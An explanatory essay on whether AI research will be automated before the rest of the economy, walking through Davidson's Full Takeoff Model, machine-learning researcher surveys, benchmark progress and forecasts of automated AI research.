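# Will AI research be automated before the rest of the economy? Two automation curves in models of AI takeoff

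## Takeoff, automation curves and the question of order

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing all of it, and then beyond. Economists and forecasters build models of takeoff to estimate how long it will last and what will drive it. Some of these models treat AI research separately from the wider economy, because AI that improves AI could shorten takeoff. AI research is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems better. It includes research on algorithms, code and training data and, in some takeoff models, research on chips. The wider economy is the production of all other goods and services.

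Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) observe in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. The paper's signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a company could operate in a city where most offices, clinics and building sites work much as they did before. Does this gap in automation matter, and will it last?

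Besides writing code, AI researchers choose experiments and interpret the results. If AI soon takes over those tasks too, it could start to improve much faster while the rest of the economy changes little. If those tasks turn out to be hard for AI, it may spread through offices and clinics first, and the money it earns there may do more for AI progress than its direct contribution to research.

### How a takeoff model works

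Many of the terms in this debate come from *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Davidson measures takeoff as the time between AI that could take over 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could take over all of them. Davidson admits that the starting point is somewhat arbitrary. But a few one-off successes, such as self-driving cars, might be enough to reach 5 percent, and by 50 percent the world might already look very different.

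Other forecasters measure takeoff from a different starting point. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, counts from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the group estimates that this would take a year and a half if nothing slows the work down. This starting point already gives AI research a special place, since much of AI research is software engineering. It does not depend on how much work in other fields, such as medicine, has been automated.

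In these models, a task is a piece of work small enough for AI to take over without taking over the whole job. Davidson counts any part of a job as cognitive if a person could in principle do it remotely, or if the human brain does it. Even a plumber's work includes some cognitive tasks, such as working out what is behind the wall.

A task pool is the set of tasks, weighted by importance, that a model combines to produce one kind of output. For GDP, Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020. For research progress, the weights depend on how much each task matters to the research. The same task can therefore count for much more in one pool than in the other. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk at Stanford, Jones (2026) puts software at about 2 percent of GDP, whereas writing code takes up a large part of AI research.

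The automation curve for a pool of tasks plots the share that AI can do against AI capability or time. An AI that wrote perfect code and did nothing else would be high on the curve for AI research but near the bottom of the curve for the wider economy.

Davidson measures capability by effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A company that doubles both its chips and the efficiency of its algorithms has four times the effective compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By that estimate, a company using the better algorithms on the same chips would have 700 times its 2019 effective compute.

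Davidson's best guess is that training AI to do every cognitive task would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it to do 20 percent of them. Davidson finds anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible, so the slope of the curve is very uncertain.

Given an automation curve, the model runs in a loop. At each step it calculates the effective compute in the largest training run, uses the curve to find the share of tasks AI can now do, and calculates how much that automation adds to research and to production. More research brings better algorithms and chips, and more production brings more money to spend on chips, so the next step starts with more effective compute than human effort alone would have reached. In simulations with the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson's computer version of this loop, automation made takeoff about 2.5 times shorter.

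### Being able to do a task and doing it

An automation curve can describe what AI is able to do or what people actually use it for, which may come years later. Davidson's curve describes ability. AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from rearranging their work to use AI for it, and could finish doing so within a year of making it a priority. For AI to readily *automate* the task, Davidson also requires enough computing power to run a copy for every person now doing it.

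The deployment lag is the time between AI being able to do a task and AI doing it in practice. In its explanation of Davidson's report, the blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that is clever enough for plumbing but can't fix a pipe until someone connects it to a robot body. Research could be delayed too. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even if AI matched human researchers at equal cost, companies might still employ people because new methods spread slowly or regulation gets in the way.

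This makes the picture of the company and the city harder to interpret than it first appears. If a clinic works as it did five years ago, someone walking past can't tell whether that is because AI can't do the work, because nobody has reorganised the clinic, or because the law requires a doctor's signature.

The lag between AI being able to do a job and being used for it is probably shorter inside AI companies. Davidson expects it to be small in AI research and chip production because neither deals with the public, so both face fewer regulations and fewer distrustful customers. If that is right, AI research could be automated before the rest of the economy even if AI gained the skills for both kinds of work on the same day. AI that can do research speeds up AI progress only when it is used.

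### Why one curve may not be enough

A model with a single automation curve can't represent AI research being automated before the rest of the economy. If AI can do 20 percent of the work in the economy, it can also do 20 percent of AI research, and the two shares stay equal until both reach 100 percent. Davidson relaxed this constraint by assuming that AI research takes somewhat less effective compute to automate. In one illustration, AI that can do 20 percent of the economy's tasks can already do 40 percent of the tasks in research on AI software and hardware.

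The difference matters because a percentage point of automation has different effects in the two pools. The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, a tiny part of any national workforce, so replacing all of them would barely change GDP. Jones works out a more generous case, in which the economy has unlimited software of every kind. People would be only about 2 percent richer, because the other 98 percent of GDP would still limit what they could produce.

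But those few thousand people set much of the pace of AI progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at research and cost no more to run than current systems, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Better AI would do more AI research, which would produce still better AI on the same chips. This software feedback loop can run quickly because a company can put an improved system to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually has to wait for factories and construction.

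Automating ordinary work has the opposite effects. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research and development, according to *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. AI that took over much of this wider labour would raise output enormously. But automating a reception desk, for example, doesn't improve AI algorithms. This kind of automation helps AI progress mainly because higher output pays for more chips and research.

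*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines both routes in one model. In the technological route, progress in one field of research raises productivity in others. In the economic route, higher output finances further research. The two reinforce each other, and growth keeps accelerating if together they outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

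Cunningham and colleagues note that the economic route already works at the scale of one company, which earns more as its AI improves and buys more chips with the money. So AI might have to be useful to many paying customers, but not to have changed GDP much, before sales make a real difference to AI progress.

Cunningham and colleagues also divide AI capabilities into narrow ones, which help find better algorithms, and broad ones, which raise economic output. In their model, if the supply of chips stays fixed, only the narrow capabilities determine whether algorithms improve at an accelerating rate. Software progress could therefore accelerate while GDP grows no faster than before. They rightly call this division a strong simplification. AI that is good at finding algorithms is probably also good at other work where it can check its answers easily, including mathematics and most programming,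 and some of that skill may carry over to work that is harder to check. Two curves still describe the situation better than one, but the boundary between the two kinds of capability is unlikely to be sharp.

### Harder ideas and weak links

Arguments about order rely mostly on two ideas from growth economics. One is that research gets harder as it goes on. In computer hardware, farming and drug development, a steady rate of progress has required more and more researchers, because earlier ones made the easier discoveries. When AI does AI research, each improvement in software also enlarges the research workforce, which helps to offset the growing difficulty.

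The returns to software research, which economists write as r, show which of these forces is stronger. The number r is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

Suppose AI has taken over all of a company's research and the company's stock of chips is fixed. Each time software efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research as the last, so the doubled workforce finishes it in the same time and progress stays steady. If r is one half, total effort has to quadruple for each doubling of efficiency. The workforce only doubles, so each doubling of efficiency takes about twice as long as the one before, and progress fades. If r is 2, total effort has to grow by only about 41 percent, and each doubling takes roughly 30 percent less time than the last. Progress speeds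 up in this case even though ideas are still getting harder to find, because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

The example simplifies real research by assuming that a million AI researchers don't duplicate one another's work and have enough chips for their experiments. Also, r cannot stay above 1 forever, because software will eventually reach physical and computational limits.

The other idea is substitutability, the degree to which more output on one task can make up for less on another. Where it is low, the slowest tasks limit the total. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links and take some of their examples from farming, where tilling and planting are both essential. A tractor can till far more land than a labourer with a spade, but if people still planted every seed by hand, the farm could harvest only what they planted.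 In an essay with the same title as the Stanford talk, Jones makes the same point about computers. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting, even if the computer can invert it in an instant.

In Davidson's report, if AI takes over half the tasks in a pool, people can move to the other half and put twice the effort into each task there, so output roughly doubles. Unlimited AI labour on the automated half would raise output by only another factor of four, on Davidson's best guess about substitutability, to about eight times the original. The same arithmetic applies to GDP and to research progress.

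In AI research the weak link could be human judgement about which ideas are worth trying, or something that thinking can't replace, such as chips for experiments or a training run that takes three months. If substitutability is high, AI researchers can work around such limits, for example by learning more from small experiments when large ones cost too much. If it is low, most of them will spend their time waiting for results. Substitutability matters most while AI does some but not all of the research, which is also when the order of automation matters. The number r becomes decisive later, once no tasks are left for people to do.

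### Three views of the order

Chan and colleagues see a serious possibility that AI will do most AI research while people still do most other work (the research-first view). Epoch AI argues that AI will take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully replace researchers (the economy-first view). A third view ties the two together. In the growth model of Jones and Tonetti, for example, AI gradually takes over tasks in both research and production, and the slowest remaining tasks hold back both.

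## How experts came to expect AI research to be automated early rather than last

In the 1990s, the roboticist Hans Moravec gave a reason to doubt that machines would learn scientific research last, even though few people can do it and most of them trained for years first. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) compares human abilities to a landscape that is slowly flooding. The water is what computers can do, and the higher the ground, the harder the ability is for them. Arithmetic and rote memorisation were lowlands that had flooded long ago. Chess and theorem proving were foothills that the water had just reached. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, and a year earlier a program called EQP had proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had been unable to prove for sixty years. The peaks were locomotion, hand-eye coordination and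 social interaction, which Moravec expected the water to cover within another half century.

Theorem proving is so low on this map because people are good at what long mattered for survival and weak at things far removed from it. Walking across a crowded room feels easy only because human brains are so well suited to it. Likewise, a skill can be rare among people without being especially hard for a computer.

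Moravec's map did not include AI research. The physicist Max Tegmark added AI design when he redrew the map for his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, and *AI: The Great Flood* discusses his version. Tegmark treated AI design as the critical water level, because machines that reach it can start to improve machines.

### What machine-learning researchers expected

Machine-learning researchers expected their own work to be among the last to be automated. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, and several co-authors surveyed them in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, which went to 1,634 authors from two leading conferences and received 352 replies.

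In each round, respondents estimated when each of four occupations would be fully automatable: truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. Fully automatable meant that machines could do the whole job better and more cheaply than people. The 2022 questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022) also included instructions to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore any advantage people have simply because they are human, as in serving on a jury.

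The question came in two wordings. Some respondents gave the number of years until the chance reached 10, 50 and 90 percent, while others gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. The table shows median answers to both wordings, from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

| Occupation | Years until an even chance | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 95% |
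| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 10% |
| All occupations | 90 | 3% |

Respondents should give the same answer to both wordings, and for truck drivers they roughly did. But when asked about AI researchers, one group put the chance of full automation within 50 years at 50%, and the other put it at 10%. The order of the occupations is the same in both columns, so it deserves more trust than the dates.

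Grace and colleagues also combined the two wordings by fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. This gave a 50% chance of automation by 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail salespeople and 2053 for surgeons. They split the figures for AI researchers by where respondents had taken their first degree: 80 years for Europe, 109 for Asia and 124 for North America. The figure for all occupations together was 122 years.

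Another change of wording made a bigger difference. Respondents gave full automation an even chance within 45 years when asked about all *tasks*, but within 122 years when asked about all *occupations*. Occupations are made up of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close. The gap was still about 70 years in 2023, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they don't know why.

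The later rounds were larger. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) drew 738 responses, and the October 2023 round drew 2,778 from six publication venues. The year by which respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to do all tasks hardly changed in the six years between the first survey (2061) and the second (2060). Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, also found 2060 in a separate 2019 survey. In the 2023 round, held in the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the estimate was 13 years earlier, at 2047. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the date for all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116.

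In the journal version of their paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that respondents in 2022 and 2023 expected truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons to be automatable later than respondents had in 2016. AI researchers were the only one of the four occupations whose forecast moved earlier. Respondents still expected AI researchers to be automatable long after truck drivers and salespeople, whom the 2023 respondents expected machines to match within roughly fifteen years.

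Grace and colleagues also asked people to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. In 2023 the most popular category was "computer and mathematical", with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare got 56 and management 49. Familiarity may explain some of this, since people know the difficult parts of their own job better than the difficult parts of a surgeon's.

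These answers are weaker evidence against a research-first takeoff than they look, partly because they concern full automation of an occupation, which is the top of the automation curve. AI could do nine tenths of AI research, and greatly speed it up, years before it could do the last tenth better and more cheaply than any person. The samples also leaned towards universities. In 2016, 82 percent of respondents worked in academia, and in 2023 researchers in industry were 61 percent as likely to respond as the average.

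### What happened instead

The 2016 respondents expected AI to fold laundry as well as a shop employee in 5.6 years, or about 2022, but to take 43 years to routinely produce publishable mathematics. Moravec's map suggests the opposite order, and so far it has been more accurate. In 2023 respondents still placed laundry in the future. The 2016 respondents also gave machines an even chance of driving trucks better and more cheaply than people by January 2027, but in December 2026 people still drive most trucks.

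Meanwhile, language models became good at programming. *Automating AI Research*, a May 2026 essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, collects much of the evidence. It reports that the best score on SWE-Bench, a test made of real faults in published software, rose from about 2 percent in late 2023 to 93.9 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. Code and mathematics suit these models because both exist in huge quantities as text and because a computer can often check the answer, for example by running a program's tests. There is no comparable check for calming an angry customer or for a task whose goal nobody has written down.

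Parts of AI research turned out to have the same convenient properties. The 2023 respondents gave even odds that by 2028 AI could download an open language model and, without help, train it further to improve its performance on a chosen test. By the spring of 2026 the best systems were doing this on a benchmark called PostTrainBench, scoring 25 to 28 percent, compared with 51 percent for versions of the same models that professional researchers had tuned. The lower scores were still enough to meet the survey's description, two years early.

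Respondents had expected AI to take 12 years to be able to replicate a published machine-learning study. The nearest test Clark cites is CORE-Bench, in which an AI has to get a paper's code running and reproduce its results. The best score rose from about 21.5 percent in September 2024 to 95.5 percent 15 months later, in December 2025. This task is easier than the survey's, because the AI starts with the paper's original code.

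### The case of mathematics

Survey respondents expected mathematics to take AI even longer than writing AI research papers. In 2023 they expected AI to need 19 years to write a paper good enough for a leading machine-learning conference and 22 years to prove theorems routinely for top mathematics journals. Solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, came last among the 39 tasks, at 27 years. They expected AI to be able to wire a new house sooner than any of these, in 17 years.

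For a while, it looked reasonable to expect AI research to be automated last. High-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. By the end of 2025, AI systems were solving problems written to be solvable only by top experts.

The first open problems that AI solved were less impressive than they sounded. Many came from a list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes the work of Thomas Bloom, who curates the list, and the hope that modern techniques would solve its more obscure problems and leave a core of interesting ones. In one project that Clark describes, mathematicians used a Google Gemini model on about 700 Erdős problems and got 13 solutions, one of which they thought was of somewhat broader interest. At that point a sceptic could fairly say that AI was solving problems few people had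 worked hard on.

That objection was out of date within the year. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), by July 2026 AI had made significant contributions to research mathematics on its own, including on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In August OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had produced results on ten open problems. The survey respondents' date for solving one such problem was 2050. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (2026) quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 of computation at an existing model's prices.

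To address the worry about obscure problems, Epoch AI built a test from open problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI sorts the problems into tiers of significance based on mathematicians' opinions, so a sceptic can't say that a high-tier problem had stayed unsolved only because people weren't interested in it.

AI research could well take longer to automate than mathematics, because a computer can check a proof line by line and mathematicians don't have to wait for a training run to finish. But the respondents relied on much the same intuition when they forecast progress on open mathematical problems as when they predicted that AI researchers would be among the last to be automated. Their forecasts for the open problems were off by more than twenty years, so that intuition now deserves little weight.

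### Forecasts since 2023

People who build takeoff models changed their assumptions before the surveyed researchers did. Davidson's report, published in June 2023, assumed that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than other cognitive work. Four months later, the third group of survey respondents named computing and mathematics as the work most likely to be automated last.

Clark wrote in the essay, "I reluctantly come to the view that there's a likely chance (60%+)" of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028, meaning an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor. Clark did not expect this in 2026, but thought a small model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two.

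The forecast depends on what AI research consists of. Clark thinks AI "cannot yet invent radical new ideas" and may not need to. Researchers occasionally have an idea such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but they mostly make a working system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. If that is right, AI could advance the field without much originality, though more slowly than with it. Clark makes a strong case that AI can do most or all of AI *engineering*, but leaves open how much of the *research* it can do. Clark also allows that mathematics and computer science may be exceptions, unusually open to invention by machines. The wave of mathematical results since the essay makes the doubt about originality look weaker, at least in fields where answers are easy to check.

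Clark's date and the survey dates are forecasts of different events, since an AI could build a successor while people still did some research tasks better or more cheaply. The forecasts also come from different people. A founder of an AI company sees more of the newest systems than most academics do, and also has more reason to believe in them. Part of the apparent shift in opinion since 2023 therefore comes from paying attention to different people.

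The companies now plan to automate AI research early. In October 2025 OpenAI announced a goal of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. Clark also points to Anthropic's work on automated safety researchers and to Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that raised $500 million to automate AI research.

September 2026 has passed, and it is hard to say whether OpenAI met its first target, because the job title "intern" doesn't specify what a model must be able to do. A model that solves famous open problems is far beyond any intern in that respect, but a good research intern can also take a vague request, run the experiments and notice when a result looks wrong. The target for March 2028 will be easier to judge if OpenAI says beforehand which parts of a researcher's job it covers.

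Some people still expect AI research to be automated last, though few of them now argue this from the rarity of research talent. Epoch AI, whose own pages record the progress in mathematics, holds the economy-first view because a researcher's job draws on so many different skills. Clark's critics can accept that AI writes excellent code and proves hard theorems, and still argue that the remaining skills will take longer to automate than many other people's entire jobs.

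## Separate task pools in the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) has a parameter for how much easier it is to automate the cognitive tasks in AI research than those in the wider economy. People who disagree about which research skills AI will master last can express their disagreement as different values of this parameter. The practice of giving AI research its own automation curve largely began with this model. Its dates are no longer useful as a forecast, because effective compute has since grown much faster than Davidson assumed. But the model still shows how a head start for research changes a takeoff, and how much that effect depends on other assumptions.

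### Three kinds of output

A production function is a formula for the amount of output produced from inputs such as workers and machines. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute, and has a level of automation, the share of its cognitive tasks that AI does.

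In the simplest version of the model, which Davidson explains in the full *Takeoff speeds report*, machines and equipment do half of the work of producing goods and services. They do 30 percent of the work of hardware research, which requires testing how materials and new chip designs behave, and none of the work of software research. Neither people nor AI can take over the work done by equipment. In the full model, some software research also depends on physical computing power for experiments, and better algorithms can't make up for a shortage of it.

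All three outputs increase the effective compute in the largest training run. Software research makes algorithms more efficient, hardware research increases the computation each dollar buys, and higher production provides more money for chips.

Davidson used past data to estimate how much progress research spending produces. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computation per dollar. The central estimate for software is 1.25 doublings, which is much less certain. Data from image recognition suggested 2.5, but Davidson halved this because researchers working on a popular image test get quick feedback, which they might not get when building something new. The simulations use values from 0.8 to 5, so without more chips, software progress fades in some simulations and accelerates in others.

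The model gives AI research a head start, but the investment boom still depends on what AI can do in the wider economy. Davidson assumes that investors and governments "wake up" to AI's potential once it can readily automate about 6 percent of economic tasks. Human input to software research then grows by about 25 percent a year instead of 20, and human input to hardware research by 17 percent instead of 4.

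### When AI takes over a task

Every cognitive task in the model has two thresholds, one for training an AI that can do it and one for running enough copies.

Davidson measures the training threshold in arithmetic operations, assuming developers still use 2020 algorithms. Davidson's central guess is that training AI to do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks takes 10^32 operations, and training it to do all of them takes 10^36. Davidson uses a formula to estimate the requirements for the shares in between, and calls the method "pretty hacky". Little evidence is available to improve on it, since nobody has ranked the tasks of a whole economy by how much training they would take.

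A task meets the running threshold when there are enough chips to replace everyone who does it. An AI for the easiest 20 percent of tasks needs about 10^15 operations per second to match one worker, and an AI for the hardest tasks needs about 10^17. These figures are two orders of magnitude apart, while the training thresholds are four apart. One reason is that an AI that takes ten times as much computation to run typically takes a hundred times as much to train. Another is that learning to do month-long projects increases the computation needed to train an AI but not to run it.

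The running threshold hardly ever matters for research, because a developer that can train an AI to do research would have plenty of chips to run it. Suppose a developer spends four months and 10^32 operations training an AI that can do everything a person can. If running one copy takes 10^16 operations per second, a tenth of the training chips could run about 100 million copies. By comparison, the model starts with 1.6 million people in software research, and Davidson thinks the true number was 10 to 100 times lower.

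The wider economy has far more workers to replace than AI research does. If capable AI turns out to take little compute to train, the first version could arrive before there are enough chips to run it across the whole economy, but there would probably be enough for research. This gives research a small head start unrelated to how hard its tasks are.

### How automation speeds up research

The simplest equation for software research in the *Takeoff speeds report* is

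I = L^(1−f) × C^f

Here I is the research input in a year, L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that AI uses for research, and f is the share of research tasks that AI does. The equation reduces to I = L when f is 0 and to I = C when f is 1.

To see what happens between these extremes, measure AI labour by the number of researchers it could replace. Take a company with 1,000 human researchers and enough computing power for the equivalent of 100,000 more. With no tasks automated, its research input is 1,000. It rises to about 3,200 when AI does a quarter of the tasks, 10,000 when AI does half, and 100,000 when AI does everything. (The equation leaves out a constant, which never more than doubles these figures.)

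In the same equation, AI adds f times the growth rate of effective compute to the growth of research input. If effective compute grows at a continuous rate of 100 percent a year, a factor of about 2.7, and human input grows at 25 percent, AI adds more growth than hiring does once it does more than a quarter of the tasks.

Hardware research also reaches this point at about a quarter. Spending on chips reaches it only when AI has automated about 45 percent of cognitive tasks in the wider economy, mainly because equipment accounts for half of production there and cognitive automation can't replace it directly. Automating research would therefore start to matter earlier than automating the wider economy, even if both pools had the same automation curve.

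The simple equation overstates how much partial automation speeds up research. With only a quarter of the tasks automated, it implies that 10,000 times as much AI labour would raise research input tenfold. But a team probably could not work ten times faster just because its programming became instant, if its members still had to plan every experiment and interpret every result themselves.

The full model corrects this by making tasks less substitutable for one another. Under Davidson's best guess, if AI does a share f of the tasks, unlimited AI labour can raise output to at most 1/(1−f)^3 times what people would produce alone. That maximum is about 2.4 times when AI does a quarter of the tasks, 8 times at half and 64 times at three quarters.

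These ceilings rise slowly at first and then very fast. While people still do most of the work, extra AI labour hits the bottleneck almost immediately, and the best way to speed up research is to automate more kinds of task. Davidson's rough guess is that bottlenecks raise the share of research tasks that must be automated before AI adds more than hiring does, from a quarter to about 35 percent.

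### A lower threshold for research

Because Davidson gives research tasks somewhat lower training thresholds, the same training run gets AI further up the research curve than up the economy's.

Suppose every research threshold is one-tenth of the matching threshold in the wider economy. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, AI reaches any given share of research tasks two years before the same share of economic tasks. Davidson expected effective compute to grow at this average pace from human effort and investment alone.

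A tenfold difference also fits Davidson's illustration, in which 40 percent of research tasks are automated when 20 percent of tasks in the economy are. If the curve rose evenly from 20 to 100 percent over four orders of magnitude, each order of magnitude would add 20 percentage points. A research curve one order of magnitude ahead would then be at 40 percent when the economy's was at 20.

If AI did only 20 percent of research tasks, it would raise research input by a factor of between 1.25 and 2, depending on how many copies were running. At 40 percent, the range is about 1.7 to 4.6, which could more than double the pace of research but falls far short of an explosion. A head start matters much more if it brings research close to full automation, because the bottlenecks then disappear.

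The parameter fixes the lead in effective compute, so the lead in years depends on how fast effective compute grows. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a later revision of the model's inputs, puts that growth at about twelvefold a year, up from about 2.5-fold in the original interactive version. A tenfold difference in thresholds gives a lead of about 11 months at the revised rate, compared with two and a half years at the original one. Someone who thinks research is much easier to automate than other work could still expect a short lead.

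Besides the training threshold, Davidson's model also treats research differently by counting each fully capable AI as about 60 times as productive in research as the person it replaces. This is because AI can think faster and doesn't sleep, and a company can run many copies of its best researcher instead of hiring people of mixed ability. This is a one-off gain, separate from the gain from running more copies.

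In the model, AI can also raise research output much more than GDP before a shortage of equipment limits it. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI doing every cognitive task, with no additional equipment, would raise GDP about sixfold and speed up progress in hardware research about a hundredfold. These guesses could be far off, but both they and the factor of 60 make research more responsive to AI than the wider economy is.

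### Why the easier pool has a slower takeoff

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces the website where anyone can change the model's inputs. Epoch AI also wrote the code and ran the 10,000 simulations for Davidson's report, each with inputs drawn at random from the ranges Davidson considered plausible. The table shows how long AI took to go from being able to automate 20 percent of each pool to all of it, in simulations where it got there by 2100.

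| Percentile | Tasks in the general economy | Tasks in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 1.6 years |
| 50th (median) | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 14.6 years |

Takeoff is slower in the research pool, even though its tasks are easier to automate, because it starts earlier, when AI is not yet doing much to speed up progress. By the time AI can do 20 percent of the economy's tasks, it may already do most research tasks, so effective compute grows much faster during the economy's takeoff.

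For example, suppose effective compute takes two years to grow by one order of magnitude, then 18 months to grow by the next, then a year, six months and three months. Each pool needs four orders of magnitude to go from 20 to 100 percent automated, and research starts one order of magnitude ahead. Research goes through the first four steps in five years, and the economy goes through the last four in three and a quarter. Research therefore starts two years before the economy but finishes only three months before it.

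The example suggests that a research-first takeoff might be easy to recognise at the start but hard to recognise by the end. The longer it takes to automate research compared with the economy, the more of its early lead research loses. In Davidson's results the median durations differ by 1.4 years, so the lead shrinks by roughly that much. The figure is only rough because the two medians can come from different simulations.

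Davidson also estimated how much the head start shortens takeoff in the wider economy. With his best-guess inputs, takeoff lasts about 12 years without help from AI, and automation shortens it to about five. The median in the random simulations is about four years, partly because Davidson rejected inputs that implied AI at the time could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of research. This ruled out many of the slower takeoffs. Allowing for the possibility that research is easier to automate reduces the median to about three years.

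So the head start removes about one year in four. That is a large effect for one parameter, but most of the reduction comes from automation itself, which would speed up progress even if both pools had the same curve. It's also best not to read much into the decimals, because *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a median of 3.6 years for the economy instead of 2.9.

Davidson ranked the ease of automating research fifth among the parameters by effect on takeoff speed, just ahead of the strength of the bottlenecks from unautomated research tasks. The top four, in order, were the total amount of training needed for AI that can do everything, the distance from 20 to 100 percent, the loss of efficiency when more researchers work in parallel, and the returns to software research.

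To get this ranking, Davidson moved one parameter at a time from its slow-takeoff value to its fast-takeoff value and kept the others fixed. A reviewer objected in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that this can mislead when the effect of one parameter depends on the values of the others. Research ease very likely interacts with bottlenecks in this way. An early start on automating research helps a lot if bottlenecks are weak, because AI that does 40 percent of research tasks can then speed research up enormously. If bottlenecks are strong, the remaining 60 percent of tasks limit the speedup. Research ease could therefore rank well above fifth for someone who disagrees with Davidson about bottlenecks.

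### What the model leaves out

The list of tasks in the model never changes, although new tasks keep appearing in real economies. Davidson answers that bottlenecks partly make up for this, because tasks that AI can't do become more important as the others get cheaper. New work for people can then count as a new use of skills that AI still lacks. This is reasonable when a researcher stops writing code and supervises AI instead. It doesn't cover the reviewer's harder case, in which AI does kinds of thinking that people never could. Such work might add to research or GDP long before AI can do everything that people do, but no task in the model represents it.

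The model also leaves out deployment lags. The one-year limit in Davidson's definition of "readily" partly allows for them, and Davidson adds about 30 percent to the length of takeoff to cover lags in AI research, the time displaced workers take to move to other tasks, and the work of gathering training data. The reviewer doubted that a lag could be included in the thresholds. Progress can accelerate without limit only if the delay between inventing something and using it shrinks towards zero, and a fixed delay of even a few months would eventually stop the acceleration.

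Lags are probably shorter inside AI companies, so the automation of research is likely to be further ahead in practice than the training thresholds imply. *GATE* (2025), a later Epoch AI model, includes some of this lag by making it costly to expand the stock of chips and other capital quickly. That slows the wider economy's response to better AI, though the cost of building factories is a different obstacle from a hospital's reluctance to change how it works.

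The model's most visible omission is physical labour. Every task is either cognitive or done by equipment. Davidson argues that the valuable part of most manual jobs is knowing what to do, and suggests treating the rest as work for equipment. On this basis, the model gives cognitive labour half of world GDP, which Davidson concedes is too high. Workers of all kinds receive only about half of world GDP, and some of that pays for physical effort. Davidson chose the figure mainly to suit the chip industry, where more of the work is cognitive.

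Leaving out physical work is a sensible choice for studying AI progress, but it makes the economy curve easy to misread. When that curve reaches 100 percent, AI can do all the cognitive work in the economy, but a great deal of physical work may still need people. Software research involves almost no physical labour, so 100 percent on its curve means AI can do the whole job. Counting physical work would widen the gap between the pools, especially if capable robots arrive late.

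Davidson also left out automation of research in fields other than AI, such as medicine and materials. Including it would make takeoff faster, but Davidson expects the early effect to be small. Doubling the labour and equipment used in production doubles output straight away, while doubling research only speeds up the arrival of new technology, which takes years to raise output as much.

Davidson gives two good reasons to doubt this. People don't want endless quantities of the same goods, so growth may need new inventions sooner than the model implies, and research may face fewer regulations than selling to the public. If so, AI could raise GDP substantially through research before it had automated much ordinary work. The model would then miss an important route to growth, because it groups all work other than AI research together.

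Data may be the most serious gap for the research-ease parameter itself. The model's inputs to AI progress are algorithms and computing power. It doesn't separately include training data or the environments in which AI learns by trial and error. Davidson says data could make takeoff slower or faster, depending on how quickly developers can produce more of it.

The availability of data also affects the order of automation, because much office work, unlike code, leaves no good record of what the worker did or whether it was right. The model can represent this difference only by lowering the training thresholds for research, as if more computation would always make up for missing data. But a company that spent a year recording how accountants work might move the economy's curve a long way without changing the research curve or using a larger training run.

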